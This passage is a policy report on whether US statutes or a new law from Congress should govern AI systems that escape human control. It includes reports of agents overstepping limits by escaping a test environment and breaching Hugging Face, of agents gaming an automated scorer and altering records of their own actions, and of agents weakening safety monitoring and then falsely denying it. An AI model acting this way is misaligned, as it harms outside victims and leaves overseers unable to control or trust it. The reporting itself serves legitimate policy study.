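# Whether existing US law can deal with AI systems that escape human control, or Congress must pass a new one

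## What losing control of an AI system means, and what the law would have to do about it

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside what its developer or user intends and people cannot readily correct or stop it. The developer is the company that trains the system. A handful of American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They increasingly run these models as agents, programs that use software tools and networks to pursue a task over many steps with little or no human supervision.

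By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law written to address the danger of an AI system escaping human control, and people disagree about whether it needs to. In September 2026, amid alarm in Washington over the subject, President Trump said the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. Many legal scholars, legislators and developers answer that the powers federal agencies, prosecutors and courts already have come from statutes written for other purposes, and that only Congress can supply duties, standards and a fair procedure.

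### Loss of control, misuse and degrees of severity

Misuse is harm done by a person who uses an AI system as a tool. Someone who has a chatbot write malicious software and then attacks a hospital with it has misused the chatbot, and courts know to look for a defendant, an intention and an act. When control of a system is lost, nobody wanted the harmful act, and the people who built or ran the system may not know that it happened. The distinction is not always clear, for example when a developer tells a model to attack a practice target and the model goes on to attack a real one.

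Experts disagree about how serious a situation must be to count as "loss of control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) collected the competing definitions in a report for Apollo Research, an organization that studies dangerous behavior in AI models. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities in AI safety, reserves the term for systems outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 defines it much more broadly. A system can meet the bill's definition in any one of several ways, including if it "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". Read literally, that covers a coding assistant that edits a file it wasn't asked to change. The choice of definition matters in a statute because it determines which events a company must report and which ones allow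 an official to intervene.

Stix and colleagues propose sorting loss-of-control events into three degrees, based on their severity (how many people they affect and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. It stays below the economic threshold that the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies use to mark out national-level events.
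- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering. People can still contain it, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent. The example given is human extinction.

The paper says that none of these boundaries is exact. They are meant partly to prevent false alarms, since officials who hear "loss of control" applied to every malfunction may stop listening. The scale also has a weakness as a basis for law, because it grades an event by its outcome, and an official who must act in the first hours does not yet know the outcome.

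The same report traces loss of control to either misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its makers did not intend, or malfunction. Because researchers poorly understand models' inner tendencies, the report recommends managing the setting in which a model works, the tools and resources it can use, and the permissions it holds. Such rules would suit a regulator, who can check whether a model had internet access without determining what it was "trying" to do.

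### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models were working through ExploitGym, a standard set of test problems, in an environment without direct internet access. They got out of that environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site stores AI models and datasets. According to a statement by OpenAI (2026), the models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out the same month, and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release. For the test, OpenAI had reduced the models' usual tendency to refuse dangerous requests and left off the safeguards used in its public products.

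The accounts give slightly different dates. OpenAI's investigators say the main attack began on July 8 and peaked between July 11 and 13 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face's own timeline runs from July 9 to July 13 (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told Reuters that the intrusion there lasted from July 11 to July 13 (carried by CTech as *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*). The differences mostly disappear if the earlier dates mark the escape from OpenAI's test environment and the later ones mark the break-in at Hugging Face. Either way, the episode lasted less than a week, and the part that harmed an outside company lasted about three days.

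The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full administrative control of at least one machine, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They obtained working credentials and some internal data, downloaded four private code repositories, and entered four accounts on four other online services. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack failed. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets that its users download.

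Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which its partly AI-based monitoring flagged and its staff contained. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, Hugging Face said that an autonomous AI agent system had attacked it and that it had reported the matter to law enforcement. At that point, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew whose system it was. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert went off at OpenAI on July 19, staff found evidence implicating their own agents on July 20, and OpenAI disclosed this publicly on July 21, eight days after the intrusion had ended.

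Hugging Face, the victim, had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI alerted it, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. Reuters could not establish whether the FBI had opened a formal investigation. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters story contained "several inaccuracies" but would not specify them. OpenAI's later technical report nonetheless agrees with the story on its main point, the delay.

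That report, published on August 26, shows that warning signs appeared weeks earlier. In May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about related activity, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". On July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on it, agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure, Axios reported. Agents read 956 stored secrets in the company's internal systems, including credentials from its security monitoring tool.

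How worried legislators should be depends partly on why the agents did it. OpenAI first said that they were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and were trying to get the answers. METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI asked to examine the episode, reached a more worrying conclusion. The agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, chiefly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They also put a large effort into altering the records of their own actions. METR praised OpenAI for handing over about 1,300 transcripts. But OpenAI set the terms of the review, which covered only July 7 to July 13, leaving out the May and June warnings and the July 19 intrusion.

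The breach counts as a deviation on the Apollo scale because the harm was limited and containment was quick. It clearly meets the definition in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill but would not meet the Singapore definition. Its low grade on the Apollo scale is largely due to who the victim was. Hugging Face, a technically strong AI company, caught the agents with its own detection system. A small hospital or a town's water utility might not have, and OpenAI could not have caught them on a victim's behalf. The case also does not fit misuse. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said his company strongly believed "there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

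Other cases from 2026 had smaller effects, but two of them went undisclosed for longer. In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, the magazine Information Age reported in November. In July Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. According to Fortune, the police learned of it about two months later and called the delay "unacceptable". On October 20, ABC News reported, OpenAI told the public about two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of those agents then falsely denied doing so. That account does not mention any authority. Such an event may have no outside victim who could call the police, so the government finds out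 when the company decides to disclose it.

### What the public says it wants

Several polls from 2026 show wide support for government action on AI and little trust in the people who build it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is based on telephone interviews with 1,397 adults between March 19 and 23 and has a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. Seventy-four percent said the government was not "doing enough to regulate the use of AI", up from 69 percent in April 2025, and 13 percent said it was. Most Republicans (59 percent) and Democrats (88 percent) said it was not doing enough. Asked whether "people or organizations that represent your interests" were leading AI development, 5 percent said yes, 47 percent said no, and nearly all the rest said they did not know enough to judge.

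Quinnipiac polled on AI again after the summer's incidents. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on September 30, found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Eighty-six percent supported requiring developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it. On a question close to the distinction between misuse and loss of control, 52 percent were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more worried about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), released a day earlier, found that 71 percent of registered voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails.

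The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research also polled 2,140 adults online and by telephone from September 24 to 28, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too fast, including 54 percent of Republicans (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The choices were "too fast", "about right" and "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

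These polls give either side only limited support. Quinnipiac's question about safety standards mentions slower development as a drawback but leaves out others, such as losing ground to China. None of these questions offered a choice between a new statute and firmer use of existing ones, and someone who wants AI under human control could be content with either if it worked.

### Where an agency's power comes from

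A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, so whether the old statutes can work depends on what powers they grant. A statute creates the agency or assigns it a job, and sets out what it may do, such as issue rules, demand documents, refuse licenses or impose fines. If an agency goes further, the affected company can sue, and a court can set the action aside. For most new rules, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 also requires an agency to publish a proposal, take public comments, explain its decision and then normally wait at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. The act has exceptions for urgent cases and for military and foreign affairs, but the ordinary route takes months or years, much longer than the attack on Hugging Face, which took days.

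Judges have also become less willing to defer to agencies about the scope of their own powers. For forty years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. A regulator that extends an old law to cover AI therefore can't count on courts to accept its reading, even if that reading is reasonable.

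An executive order does not get around this, because it binds a private company only if a statute or the Constitution gives the president authority over what the company does. In 1952, President Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court held in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no such authority. The president can still use an order to tell agencies which of their powers to use and how soon, to set up task forces, or to change the terms on which the government buys software. But orders are easy to undo. President Biden signed an order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

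The major questions doctrine makes it even harder to use old laws in ambitious ways. An agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress, not just a plausible reading of a vague phrase. The Supreme Court first used the doctrine's name in a majority opinion in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not rely on a seldom-used section of the Clean Air Act to shift the country's electricity generation away from coal. The Court considered the size of the claimed power, the novelty of the agency's reading, and Congress's repeated consideration of similar schemes without passing them. In 2023 the Court relied on the doctrine again to strike down President Biden's cancellation of about $430 billion in student loans.

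In February 2026 the Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not let the president impose tariffs. The 1977 law lets the president "regulate" imports in a declared emergency but does not mention tariffs, and President Trump had used it to impose them on most of the world. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the major questions doctrine applied even to an emergency statute that touches foreign affairs, but only two other justices joined that part of the opinion. The other three in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case. The doctrine's reach in security and foreign policy is therefore less settled than the vote suggests.

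The consequences for AI depend on how much an official tries to do. If an agency claimed that a decades-old statute that doesn't mention AI let it license every frontier model in the country, a challenger could raise every point that counted against the agency in *West Virginia*, because the sums at stake are enormous, the reading would be new, and Congress has considered AI bills without passing them. An order about one dangerous model, under a law whose words already cover the act in question, would be much easier to defend. The harder cases fall between these, such as a series of individual orders that together amount to a licensing system.

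### Four tasks at three moments

To deal with a breach like the one at Hugging Face, a government must be able to learn of a danger, test for it, stop it, and hold someone responsible for harm. A power that helps with one of these tasks may not help with the others. For example, a prosecutor can punish a company after an attack but cannot ordinarily inspect its models beforehand, and an agency with skilled testers may have no authority to act on what they find.

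The timing of the power matters as much. A developer trains a model, usually uses it inside the company for a period, and then may release it to the public. Stopping the model gets harder along the way because anyone who holds its weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run a copy. An order to the developer can cover every copy while the weights are only on its servers, but no order can recall them once the developer has published them for download.

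| Task | Training | Internal use | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn | The developer reports large training runs and warning signs during them | The developer reports escapes and near misses, even with no outside victim | Users, victims and researchers can report too |
| Test | Outsiders examine unfinished versions | Outsiders examine the model without its public safeguards, and the barriers around it | Outsiders examine the version that customers get |
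| Stop | An official halts the run | An official orders a shutdown or cuts the model's access to networks | An official blocks the launch or suspends the service; published weights stay out |
| Hold responsible | Penalties for unsafe training or false reports | Penalties, and damages for outsiders whom the model harms | Penalties, and damages for users and outsiders |

The July breach belongs mainly in the middle column because it happened during internal testing. The model that carried out most of it was never going to be sold, so a law that applied only at release would not have covered it. The training column is also relevant, because OpenAI's investigators found that during one training run some models had earned rewards after exploiting their surroundings in ways nobody intended, which can reinforce that behavior.

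A duty to report confirmed breaches would have produced no report from OpenAI before July 20, because the company did not know about the breach. A duty that also covered near misses could have brought the May observations or the June 27 alert to the government weeks before the attack, but only if someone had judged them serious enough to report. The staff on call did not think them serious enough to stop a test. Outside testers would have needed access to the models with their safeguards off, and would also have needed to check whether the test environment could contain them. A power to stop the models would have come too late for Hugging Face unless an official had used it in response to those early warnings, though there was still activity to stop inside OpenAI on July 19.

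Establishing responsibility is the task that the government visibly began. In the last week of August, about six weeks after the intrusion, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve its documents. They were seeking evidence from the same company that had decided how much to publish about the intrusion.

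## The view that the government already has the powers it needs

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development and more government oversight. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon backed him. President Trump replied in social media posts on September 14. "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" he wrote, according to KSL's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*, a Reuters story. He added that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He named no statute in the posts that news agencies quoted, but he gave the example that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

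House Speaker Mike Johnson relied more on the companies themselves. "They don't need the government to tell them to slow it down," he told reporters on September 15, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). He said they could regulate themselves and should slow down if they wanted to. Two days earlier he had told CNN that "we have to resist Congress jumping in" with an emergency moratorium. But he also said that "you need independent auditors" and transparency from developers. He did not explain, in Reuters' account, who would require either.

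David Sacks was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks told the two companies the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He objected to the antitrust waiver they wanted in return, arguing that it would let them "form a cartel". He also opposed letting official approval of models replace product liability, the law that makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product.

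Of the three, only Trump made a claim about how strong existing laws are. Johnson and Sacks mostly argued that the government needs less power than the reformers think. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other.

### An order that worked within hours

The best evidence for Trump's claim is that the executive branch has already used existing law to get a frontier AI model taken offline, which skeptics say it can't do. In June 2026, it issued an order under export controls, the rules that let the Commerce Department require a license before technology goes to foreigners. Anthropic responded by taking the model offline within hours. A regulator with a licensing law written for this purpose could hardly have acted faster.

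But an order like that works only if officials know which model to stop. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI itself did not know until the attack was over. The president must also be willing to use the power against this danger. In the same series of posts, Trump called the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a hoax, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), an Associated Press story.

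Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, raised a milder version of this concern in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He said he was glad the administration was already doing some informal AI testing, but he wanted "a little more process around it" so that the testing would continue.

### Agencies already regulate the places where harm would occur

An AI system that misdirects an aircraft or cheats a borrower causes harm in an industry that already has a federal regulator. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, said in 2023, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." The most careful argument for relying on those regulators is *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* (Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues, 2024), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University.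 It sets out a method that a non-lawyer could use to find which powers already apply, and tries it on commercial aviation.

1. List the industries likely to adopt AI and pick one. The authors chose transportation.
2. Divide it into smaller fields and choose one of those. They took aviation, which has long used automation and has a large literature on what goes wrong with it.
3. Pick specific uses of AI. Theirs were air traffic control and the systems on board an aircraft.
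4. Find the responsible department, then the agency within it. This led them to the Department of Transportation and its Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).
5. Find the offices that oversee each use, and the statutes that give them their powers.
6. Compare the existing rules and procedures with what AI does now and might do later, and note what is missing.

An official can also run the exercise in reverse, starting with an agency's offices and asking what AI each might meet.

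The CSET researchers found that the FAA's power to "develop, alter, test, and evaluate systems, procedures, facilities, and devices" is broad enough to cover AI in air traffic control. The agency has even more control over what is on board, because an aircraft cannot legally fly without an FAA certificate. The FAA also licenses pilots and approves their training. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, the researchers pointed out that the FAA's power to set safety standards for aircraft and their parts "applies whether or not AI systems are present on the aircraft". They concluded that the agency probably needed no new authority for onboard AI.

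Corrigan and colleagues found gaps mostly in how the FAA uses its powers. To approve software, the agency expects "repeatable and deterministic results", which are hard to get from AI, and its certification practices do not consider the quality of the data used to train a model. Pilot training would need to cover AI's quirks and the temptation to trust it too much. The FAA did not appear to employ the experts it would need to make these changes. It had filled earlier staffing gaps by handing some certification work to outside parties, and watchdog groups had warned for years that it supervised them poorly. There were also no common standards for testing whether an AI system is safe. Corrigan and colleagues expected other agencies to face the same shortages of experts and testing standards.

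One case in the study comes close to loss of control, although it did not involve AI. Boeing changed the flight software of its 737 Max in a way that made it harder to override, and did not give pilots adequate notice or training. The change contributed directly to two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had full legal power over the aircraft and had certified it. The case is a problem for both sides of the AI debate, because full legal power did not prevent the crashes, and a new statute would also depend on an agency with enough skilled people to catch such a fault.

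Sector regulators oversee the use of AI in their own industries, but a frontier model may cause harm before anyone puts it to use. Corrigan and colleagues conceded that some general-purpose chatbots "may not fall neatly under the jurisdiction of any particular agency". The July breach began in a software test inside OpenAI that required no regulator's certification. Sector regulators could still make likely victims harder to attack, for example by requiring stronger cybersecurity at airlines, banks and hospitals. That would limit the damage from an escaped system, but the government might still not know that one had escaped.

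*How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbs-Allsopp, Shaw et al., June 2024), like CSET's work that year, looked for powers in existing law. It was written for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and the policy group Governing for Impact. It covered the White House and its budget office, the Labor and Education departments, and the housing and financial regulators, and made more than 80 recommendations. According to Axios (2024), the powers it listed included emergency powers and the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense.

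The inventory shows that relying on existing law was not a Republican idea, and that many of its supporters did not consider it a substitute for new legislation. The inventory called new AI legislation "vital" but wanted agencies to act because Congress probably wouldn't. It did not assess how well each recommendation would survive a lawsuit, though it described that assessment as necessary before acting on any of them. Later that month, the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* ended the deference that might have helped agencies defend new interpretations of existing statutes.

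### Speed, and thresholds that age

The government can use its existing powers now. Corrigan and colleagues argued that a new AI agency would take years to fund and staff, and longer to establish itself in Washington. They also thought it would be easier to teach aviation experts about AI than to teach AI experts about every industry that uses it.

Sacks also objected to writing technical limits into law. In October 2026 Anthropic was circulating a draft bill that classed a model as a frontier system if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or ten trillion trillion arithmetic steps. Sacks wrote that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He has a point, because computing gets cheaper, and a threshold that covers only a few giants when Congress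 votes may cover ordinary startups some years later.

Congress could avoid that by letting an agency adjust the number. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold and lets the European Commission amend it. The claim about speed is also weaker than it looks, because an agency can have a power without being ready to use it. In 2019, Trump ordered agencies to review what authority they had over AI, and Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues found that only the Department of Health and Human Services appeared to have answered in detail. After Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's AI order, he took more than 16 months to issue a fuller one of his own, according to ABC News. Agencies can act quickly when an existing rule fits, but if they have to write a new one, they face the same notice, comment and litigation whether the statute behind it is old or new.

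### Competition with China

Trump and Johnson both said that restraint at home would help China. Trump wrote that the only one happy about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers "is China". Johnson said that with a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China", with serious consequences for national security. The argument is strong against any limit that binds only American developers. If the United States halts a training run and China doesn't, a Chinese developer may produce the same dangerous capability slightly later, and American officials cannot inspect that developer or order it to stop. Johnson expected Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to discuss AI when they met. He thought the two countries should "make commitments to one another", but he rejected the idea of a transnational agency to regulate AI.

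This argument against slowing down, though, applies equally to old laws and new ones. The country loses as much time when the government takes a model offline under existing export controls as when it does so under a new act. Many proposed duties, including the auditing and transparency that Johnson himself supports, would also be far less restrictive than a moratorium.

Altman accepted that slowing down would have drawbacks but wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He wanted the government's help with international coordination, which would address the China problem more directly than leaving American companies alone. The hard part is getting China to agree to such coordination and keep to it, and nobody in this exchange offered evidence on whether it would.

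### Developers' own motives

Johnson argues for self-regulation on the reasonable assumption that a company whose agents break into other people's computers risks lawsuits, lost customers and a criminal investigation, and that it knows its own systems better than any official does. Sacks similarly argued that product liability and market pressure already discipline developers. He said of the wider alarm, "I think this is becoming a panic," according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

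Some evidence suggests that developers will restrain themselves. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training for its next model by six weeks (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). The leading developers also signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29.

A careful company bears the whole loss from a delay, while its rivals share the benefit. Amodei himself concluded that "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." The Center for a New American Security (2025), a defense think tank, had judged a year earlier that private companies lacked the commercial incentives to manage these risks to the national interest. OpenAI's staff had strong reasons to avoid a scandal, but they let the test continue after a security tool raised an alert on June 27. Product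 liability is also limited here because it covers products, and one of the models in the July attack was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell.

Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican who rejected Trump's "hoax" label, suggested a middle course. The industry would first work out its own rules, and Congress would then write some of them into law, with consequences for companies that broke them.

### The charge of regulatory capture

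Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Sacks made the charge after Amodei published a second essay, on November 30, asking Congress for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators working inside AI developers, and a government power to block training or releases. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," Sacks wrote, and he argued that they would not work for the many small, custom models that businesses use. An audit might cost a company with ten employees about as much as it costs one with thousands, so a rule that applies to both protects the larger company from competition, even if that isn't the rule's purpose.

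Trump suggested almost the opposite, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy" if strongly implemented. The same rules can't both ruin the largest developers and entrench them, and the outcome would depend on the details of the bill.

Sacks has conceded that some ideas in Anthropic's draft "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". That leaves a dispute about which developers the law should cover. Exempting small developers would address much of his objection, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

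Existing agencies can also be captured by the companies they regulate. Corrigan and colleagues report that critics have faulted the FAA for being too close to the companies it oversees and for letting some of them certify their own work. Sacks himself has questioned the independence of METR, the evaluator that reviewed the July breach. For Johnson's independent auditors to settle anything, someone has to decide who counts as independent, and a statute is one way to do that.

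### Which danger these arguments address

Trump and Johnson both considered the risk of losing control of AI, and both played it down. Roll Call reports that Johnson thought fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated. But Trump's example of a working guardrail was about human conduct, as he spoke of stopping "AI 'people'". KSL's story also described the executives' concern as "misuse", although Amodei had warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's might be able to take over the entire internet. Sacks addressed superintelligence directly, but his remedy was for companies to choose not to build it.

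The legal researchers studied problems other than AI escaping human control. Corrigan and colleagues examined unreliable software, confused pilots, excessive trust in automation and attacks by outsiders. Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues examined uses such as automated lending and tenant screening, where the usual harm is an unfair decision about a person. Their findings are good evidence that old statutes can apply to AI in regulated industries, but they do not show how an official could have used one to discover, in June 2026, that OpenAI's agents were getting out of their test environment.

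## The view that Congress must pass a new law

People who want a new law usually accept that the government already has some power over AI developers. They disagree about why that power is inadequate, and so about what Congress should add.

### A survey of existing powers

In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, surveyed the existing powers that might apply. The survey, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, considers whether they could support all of an ambitious system in which the government would track and license the chips for frontier AI and the training of models, and license the models' release. Its "short answer" is "no", and it concludes that a robust system "would almost certainly require new legislation".

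The table follows the Institute's own ranking, with the most relevant powers first.

| Existing power | Possible use on frontier AI | Chance of use, as LawAI saw it in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Make developers report on training and tests; steer chips to companies that meet conditions | Already in use for reporting; more uses reasonably likely |
| Export controls | Require a license before chips, software or weights go abroad | Already in use for chips; new uses likely |
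| Emergency powers | Restrict dealings with foreigners; close data centers | In use for checks on cloud customers; closures unlikely |
| Conditions on federal money | Write safety practices into contracts and grants | Reasonably likely |
| Federal Trade Commission | Sue over unfair or deceptive practices; demand information | Somewhat likely for tracking, unlikely for licensing |
| Review of foreign investment | Block foreign stakes in AI companies | Unlikely, except in support |
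| Atomic Energy Act | Control models that could produce nuclear weapons data | Somewhat unlikely |
| Copyright law | Halt training on copyrighted works | Unlikely |
| Antitrust law | Leave developers free to agree on safety limits | Unlikely, except to help private agreements |
| Biological and chemical weapons laws | Sue to stop the release of a model that would help weapon makers | Unlikely |
| Controls on dangerous pathogens | Regulate models that design genes or drugs | Unlikely |

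Even the powers near the top have large gaps. A company can avoid the conditions on federal money by not taking the money. Export rules generally exempt software that anyone can download, so they can't easily stop a developer from publishing a model's weights. No president since the Cold War has used the Defense Production Act's power to allocate chips and other goods.

The survey's "no" is based on a demanding standard, though. Requiring only incident reports and a way to stop one dangerous model would take much less than a national licensing system. The survey also deals mostly with misuse, such as terrorists making weapons or foreign states launching cyberattacks. It is dated as well, because the reporting rules and the checks on cloud customers both came from Biden's AI order, which has been revoked.

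### A switch without a standard

The June 2026 export-control order used a power near the top of that list. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreigners from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone. Three days later Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, published the best-known argument that such orders need a new law as their legal basis.

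Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal basis plausible, though he doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export. He objected more to how the government had decided, calling the order a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts". David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a jailbreak (a way past the model's safeguards) that could make the model work as a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up only minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

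The government had not published a rule on how bad a jailbreak must be to justify a shutdown, so outsiders had no standard for checking either account. A source told Axios' *AI+ Government* that an agreed way of grading jailbreaks might have prevented the export controls. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. It had also been fighting Anthropic for months over a Pentagon blacklisting, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein concluded that if the government intends to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must supply "meaningful standards and a defined process".

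This was a single order, and if Sacks's account is right, an official with a clear standard might have made the same decision. The argument also does not show that the standard has to come from Congress, since Commerce could publish one itself. Rozenshtein is not independent of the Institute that wrote the survey, because he is a visiting senior fellow there, according to the podcast episode *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026).

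### Developers who ask for rules

Two days before the Commerce letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a law that would let the government block his company's products. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that nobody could tell in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, and that detailed rules might have created busywork while missing the real dangers. Anthropic had therefore supported laws that only required developers to disclose their safety procedures and serious incidents. Amodei thought the cyber abilities of a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had ended that stage.

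Amodei proposes regulating AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aviation. A qualified outside tester, public or private, would examine every AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tester would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. If a model posed unacceptable risks in those areas, the government could block its release or reverse it. Amodei asked for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", but the essay doesn't specify them.

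The proposal explicitly names loss of control, but power over release alone would not have stopped the July breach. Amodei's requirements for testing and prompt incident reports might have helped, depending on when they applied. His November plan also covered training. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) noted that the June ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted accusations of regulatory capture. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* later made that accusation.

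Support for some government role extends well beyond Anthropic's management. On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, employees of the leading developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) and counted 1,224 signatures. By one tally, the signers included about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter.

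The signatories warned that AI may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that no company or country wants to slow down alone, because its competitors would not slow down too. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a pause or mention a statute, so their letter is weaker evidence for legislation than people sometimes claim. Existing law might provide part of what they asked for. The Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies and gives those companies a defense against antitrust suits. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* suggests using it for an agreed pace of training. But a company could refuse to join,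 and the act does not bind Chinese developers.

Others in the industry complained about how the government was treating them. In late June the administration was still blocking Fable 5 without saying why, and had pressed OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to approved partners. Politico reported that some in the industry now missed Biden's approach. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, writes that executives at frontier developers believed the case-by-case approach did more damage than anything Biden had proposed. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which summarizes the Politico story, attributes a very similar judgment to Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, who called the system "almost vibes-based". Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, said there was a "real need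 for a formal process".

The industry is divided on this. In October, ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026) reported that founders and investors at a San Francisco technology event were delighted with the White House's hands-off approach, though few of them had a frontier model that the government could block.

### Four different complaints

Advocates of a new law often run together four claims about existing powers:

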